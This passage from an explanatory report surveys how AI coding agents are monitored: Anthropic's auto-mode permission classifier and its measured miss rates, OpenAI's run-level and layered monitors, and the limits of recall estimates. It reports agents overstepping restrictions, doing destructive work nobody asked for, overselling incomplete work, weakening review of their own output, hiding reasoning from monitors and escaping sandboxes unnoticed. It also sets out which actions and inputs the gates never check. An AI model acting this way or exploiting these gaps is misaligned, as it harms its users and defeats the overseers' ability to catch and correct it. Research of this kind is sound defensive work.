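Access to tools raised the average F1 score of GPT-5 mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek V3.2 from 64 to 77. The gain was largest for slide presentations, at 25 to 31 points, and smallest for databases, at 2 to 6. Perhaps this is because a monitor can infer most of what a database command does from the command itself, but can infer little about how a slide looks from a list of clicks. Setia and colleagues found the same difference between the browser and the file system.

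A better model can make up for some of this. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them.

Shi and colleagues also varied how many times DeepSeek could consult the environment. Its scores rose with the limit in every kind of task they tried, most steeply when the limit was low. This gives some support to the worry that a judge that investigates less will miss more. More reasoning helped less consistently. GPT-5 mini did better at medium effort than at low, then slightly worse at high, and DeepSeek gained nothing from a reasoning mode.

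AJ-Bench had no judge that read only the state, so it can't show whether two separate verdicts beat a combined one. Its results do suggest that a combined judge assesses task success much better than a record judge. The evidence on harm is mixed. Setia and colleagues' combined judge caught 20 of the 22 browser harms, while the record judge caught five. On OS-Harm, the combined judge caught only one more harm than the record judge and raised more than twice as many false alarms.

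A record judge can also be improved without giving it access to the environment. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that reads the agent's actions and screenshots. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. It then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, which keeps it from overlooking a brief but important screen in a long run. In a separate pass, it looks for side effects nobody asked for, such as a warranty added to a purchase.

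Rosset and colleagues' verifier wrongly accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier verifiers. They call these errors false positives, but they would be misses for a monitor that looks for failures. The verifier agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. Rosset and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combined effect of these design choices.

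Setia and colleagues' record judge was much simpler, so a better one would probably have caught some of the harms it missed, especially where the evidence was on the screen. Even a better judge couldn't have found the outside address in the mailing list from the first section, because the agent never opened the list.

### How an investigating judge differs from an anomaly detector

The state judge in Setia and colleagues' study starts from a definition of harm, identifies which facts would show that the harm had occurred, and looks them up. Unlike an anomaly detector, it never learns what the environment normally looks like, and nothing in this process would lead it to examine a log file or cache unrelated to those harms.

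The study therefore doesn't test the prediction that anomaly detectors raise many false alarms in changing environments. The state judge's false positive rate of 16% and its high recall in the file system and the browser don't show how often an anomaly detector would raise false alarms or whether it would find the same harms. The fingerprint in OS-Sentinel is more like an anomaly detector, because it reacts to any change in the files it covers. But it applies a fixed rule to every change and doesn't learn which ones are normal, so it doesn't test a statistical detector either.

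Setia and colleagues think they can reduce the state judge's false alarms by requiring it to cite specific evidence for each problem it reports and to give no verdict otherwise. That might stop it from reporting damage when the environment is only untidy, but it might also produce more missing verdicts, which were already common in the browser.

Large environments pose a different problem for an investigating judge, which has to decide where to look. About ten tool calls can cover most of the likely places in a container or a single browser profile, but not in a company network with thousands of accounts. There, a judge that can't read the agent's record has few clues about which accounts to open first.

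## What companies report from monitors in use

Anthropic and OpenAI both run monitors on coding agents that do real work. Anthropic's main monitor is an action-level gate. OpenAI started by reviewing finished runs and later added a monitor that can pause a run in progress. Unlike researchers running an experiment, who usually know which runs are harmful, these companies have to estimate recall from the few harmful cases they have found or from cases they created themselves.

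### Anthropic's gate for single actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands and file changes. Users approved 93% of these requests, and Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier handles most of these approvals. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, while sessions launched by scripts or other programs still started in manual mode.

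Many actions never reach the classifier. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run automatically, and so does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because users can review them later through version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It also judges commands that the user has allowed with a very broad rule, because auto mode ignores such rules. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code.

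The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's messages, which could sway the classifier toward allowing a bad action, or the results that tools return, which may contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. But when Anthropic added the messages and results back, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent trying to be helpful does more than its user would approve.

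The classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the script does. When an agent delegates work to a second agent, the classifier checks the assignment, then reviews everything the second agent did when the work comes back. This review is a sequence-level check in a mostly action-level system, and it can only add a warning.

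Each judged action first goes through a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If the check flags the action, the classifier processes the same input again and writes out its reasoning before deciding.

### What the March 2026 figures measure

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
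| Real calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The false positive rate is the best-supported figure, since 0.4% of 10,000 is about 40 calls, but it describes only Anthropic's own staff.

The 17% miss rate is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harm that nobody noticed. If such harm is harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher. The synthetic leaks give a narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but only for the kinds of leak that Anthropic generated.

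### Why most misses concerned consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It read too much into vague requests and sometimes took the user's approval of an earlier, similar action to cover the new one. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

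Consent is often the only difference between a harmful action and a harmless one, which makes the problem hard. For example, deleting a code branch is harmful if the user meant a different branch. Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that read only the tool calls. It missed the fewest harmful actions, presumably because it had no user messages to misread as consent, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. User messages therefore help the gate pass legitimate work but also lead it to pass some harmful actions. Setia and colleagues' record judge had a similar weakness.

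Consent may also explain why the gate did better on the synthetic leaks. The slower check dismissed about 4% of the fast check's correct alarms there, compared with 11% for overeager actions. Users seldom write anything that could be mistaken for permission to send secrets to a stranger. Anthropic has since put data leaks in a category that the classifier is designed never to approve, even when the user asks. Users who want to send the data have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. This takes consent out of the decision but also blocks some legitimate uploads.

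### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open which items the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old build files. They led to 253 actions that changed something, and the gate missed 81.0% of the harmful ones.

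BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, adds a false positive rate of 19.8% and the counts behind both rates. Combining those counts with Ji and colleagues' separate rates for the 160 actions that the classifier judged gives the full breakdown:

| | Blocked | Judged and allowed | Never judged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 27 | 64 | 51 | 142 |
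| Harmless actions | 22 | 47 | 42 | 111 |

The exemption for edits inside the project accounts for 51 of the 115 misses. The gate did worst on clearing out build files, where it missed 92.9% of the harm. Agents often did this task by editing files instead of running commands. Anthropic exempts these edits because users can review them later, but that reason is weaker when an edit takes effect at once.

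However, the exemption isn't the main explanation for the missed harm. Even if the gate had blocked all 51 exempt actions, it would still have missed 45% of the harm. It blocked 30% of the harmful actions it checked and 32% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks a block was no evidence that an action was harmful.

This result is startling given the gate's good figures on ordinary traffic, but the choice of tasks probably explains most of it. Nearly every request depended on how far the user's permission extended, which is what the classifier judges worst. Some of the false positives may also reflect a difference in definition. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised, so it may block an agent that has correctly guessed what a vague request meant, which the benchmark would count as a false positive. The labels may also contain errors,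 since according to BestHub a Claude model assigned them, with some human verification.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the difference in workload. That seems right, but it means that neither figure is the gate's general miss rate. Users who give precise instructions will rarely run into the cases Ji and colleagues tested, but they may run into them often if they write "tidy up the old jobs" and leave the agent unattended.

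### How the gate compares with people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between auto mode and human reviewers. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

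The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the gate's recall didn't change. Of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, the testers refused six, so requiring approval from both the testers and the gate would have raised recall only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic gives no false positive rate for this study, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully. Real users' 97% approval rate for permission requests doesn't show how carefully they read, because most of those requests are probably safe. The study's commands were clearly dangerous, so they were much easier to judge than the ambiguous actions in Ji and colleagues' test.

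The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the tester study because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the task. It also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm will be lower even if serious harm is just as common.

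Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test resistance to prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times against each model. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% (about two in 2,160) succeeded when those models ran without the gate, so the test could show very little about what the gate adds. The results are more informative about OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with an automatic reviewer. The reviewer apparently prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded, though OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published the results.

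### How state can settle what a command means

Some commands are harmless or destructive depending on the state of the environment. One common command resets a project to its last saved version, which is harmless if the user has saved all their work but can otherwise destroy a day of it. Similarly, uploading code to the team's repository is routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public. The classifier may not be able to determine from the command or the conversation whether the work is saved or the repository is private.

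Anthropic therefore began giving the classifier some facts about state. The classifier receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an upload.

These changes followed a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by adding the facts about repositories and new rules for handling data. Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

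The result for unseen attacks is good evidence that the changes helped. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from state, because the new rules were introduced at the same time. Anthropic also doesn't report whether false positives rose. The 7% isn't comparable with the earlier 17%, because it comes from deliberate attacks rather than an agent's own overeager actions.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs a command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and shows the approver what changed. In two of the paper's examples, auto mode allowed a command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the user didn't know its side effects. One was a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other was a database update that also deleted three tables. The approver blocked both because the report showed the overwritten file and a database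 that had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The agent then found a safe way to finish each task.

The median report is 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the raw event trace. On the SABER tasks, a decision took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added about half a second for each allowed command. A run with 300 decisions would spend roughly 15 minutes waiting for approval. The two cases show that this kind of evidence can reveal harm that auto mode misses, but they don't show how often it would. The method also needs an environment that the operator can isolate, which is easy for a small project but often impossible for a company's live systems.

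These systems use state to answer a specific question about a specific command, so they don't test anomaly detection, and neither does Setia and colleagues' state judge. Anthropic gives no error rates for an anomaly detector that examines state.

### OpenAI's review of whole runs

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model, that reads each session after it ends. Unlike Anthropic's gate, it examines the agent's written reasoning as well as its tool calls. It sends suspicious sessions to human reviewers.

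The flags arrive within 30 minutes of the end of a run, according to AINews. That is fast for a review, but the detection delay also includes the rest of the run after the agent goes wrong. If an agent goes wrong one hour into a three-hour task, the alarm may come two and a half hours later.

The roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months amount to about seven a day, few enough for people to read every one.

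Reviewing finished sessions became less adequate once OpenAI had a model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using such a model, it kept trying after earlier models would have given up, and in some cases it overstepped its restrictions in ways the company's tests hadn't anticipated. OpenAI paused access and concluded from this experience that approving actions one at a time wasn't enough, for the same reason as in the accounting example.

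The replacement monitor reads the whole run as it develops and can pause the session for the user to review what happened and either stop the agent or let it continue. This allows a sequence-level monitor to prevent some actions, as a gate does. It should work best against harm that takes many steps, since a single destructive command may finish before the pause.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved and running it again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but OpenAI gives no counts. New kinds of failure would probably be harder to catch, because OpenAI already knew about these incidents and had used them to design the safeguards. The company judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, but this is debatable. One missed command would have shut down every process the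 agent had permission to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. That suggests a noticeable number of false alarms, but the company doesn't give a rate.

### Four layers and a human response

By October 2026, OpenAI's internal monitoring had four automated layers followed by a human response. The layers were activation probes, a reviewer based on a language model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

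As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The builder learns w and b from examples of harmful and harmless behaviour. The model has to compute h anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing to run and can score every step. But only someone with access to the model's internals can build one, and it needs retraining for each new model, because the same position in the list will mean something different.

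Raghav's probe lost most of its recall when the threshold was strict enough to keep false alarms per run low. The first probe in a series can use a looser threshold, but as in any two-stage filter, later layers can't catch harm that it doesn't pass on.

### Why alert counts don't give recall

Companies can't calculate a monitor's recall from its alerts alone, because the alerts don't include the harmful runs it missed. A thousand alerts from tens of millions of runs could mean that the agents almost never misbehave or that the monitor misses nearly all of their misbehavior.

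Employee reports provide a partial check. According to AINews, OpenAI's monitor caught every incident that employees had reported on their own. If there were ten such incidents, recall on that kind of incident could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. People mostly report harm that is easy to see, which is probably also easier for a monitor to detect.

OpenAI lists three ways of evaluating its layered system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, red-teaming (attacks by people trying to defeat the system), and audits of current internal traffic. The tests and red-teaming measure recall on harm that people have already found or imagined. An audit can also reveal other harm, if it includes runs the monitor didn't flag.

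Suppose a company has 10 million unflagged runs and 400 correct alarms. Reviewers carefully read a random sample of the unflagged runs and find no harm. The table, which uses invented numbers, gives the largest number of missed harmful runs consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

| Runs audited | Share of unflagged runs | Harmful runs missed, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
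| 5,000 | 0.05% | about 6,000 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1% | about 300 | 57% |
| 500,000 | 5% | about 60 | 87% |

A company learns almost nothing about recall from auditing 5,000 runs, because harm is so rare that the sample could easily miss thousands of harmful runs. Random checks become informative only when they cover a substantial share of the traffic, and at that scale a language model has to read the runs. If that model resembles the monitor, it may miss the same harm, and the estimate of recall will be too high. A company can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily, such as runs that scored just below the threshold, and weighting the results to correct for this. It still has to sample low-scoring runs, because they include the harmful runs that the monitor rated least suspicious.

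### How often coding agents misbehave

Estimates of the base rate of misconduct vary widely. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, an AI research organisation. Some sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. An LLM judge read the transcripts and looked for two kinds of misconduct. One was overselling, such as declaring an incomplete task finished. The other was weakening the review or monitoring of the agent's work without permission, for example by merging code into the main version. Zhang counted a case as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent or had serious consequences.

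| Sessions | Severe weakening of oversight | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates come from a sequence-level monitor, so they include its errors. Zhang designed the judge to avoid false positives in severe cases, and the near-zero rates at Transluce suggest that this worked, at least for sessions of that kind. The judge's recall is unknown, so severe misconduct could be more common than the table shows.

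The difference between the two groups greatly affects a monitor's precision. The monitor in the first section's table had a precision of about 25% at a base rate close to SWE-chat's, but its precision would be under 2% at a base rate of 0.1%. A company therefore can't safely predict precision using the base rate of another group's agents, even when both groups use agents to write code.

OpenAI's rate of at most one moderate alert per 10,000 runs is around 190 times lower than the 1.9%. The two monitors look for different things, apply different standards of severity and cover different people's work, so the gap doesn't show that OpenAI's agents behave that much better.

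### Newer models and existing monitors

Error rates may also change as agents become more capable. In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They based this on tests of new models before release.

One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning on hard problems, where a monitor can read it. The Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 reports some of the results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models are also better at following instructions to leave specified content out of their reasoning, although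 they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. Both trends threaten monitors that depend on written reasoning, such as OpenAI's, more than Anthropic's gate, which never reads it.

The institute also tested a monitor that reads only actions, while models tried to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox. Of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out, 45% succeeded without an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an unnoticed escape. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

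The monitor missed at least 45% of these attempts. The 45% figure counts only successful escapes, and a failed attempt that raised no alarm would also be a miss. Part of the rise from 15% may reflect a model that is better at escaping rather than harder to spot. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
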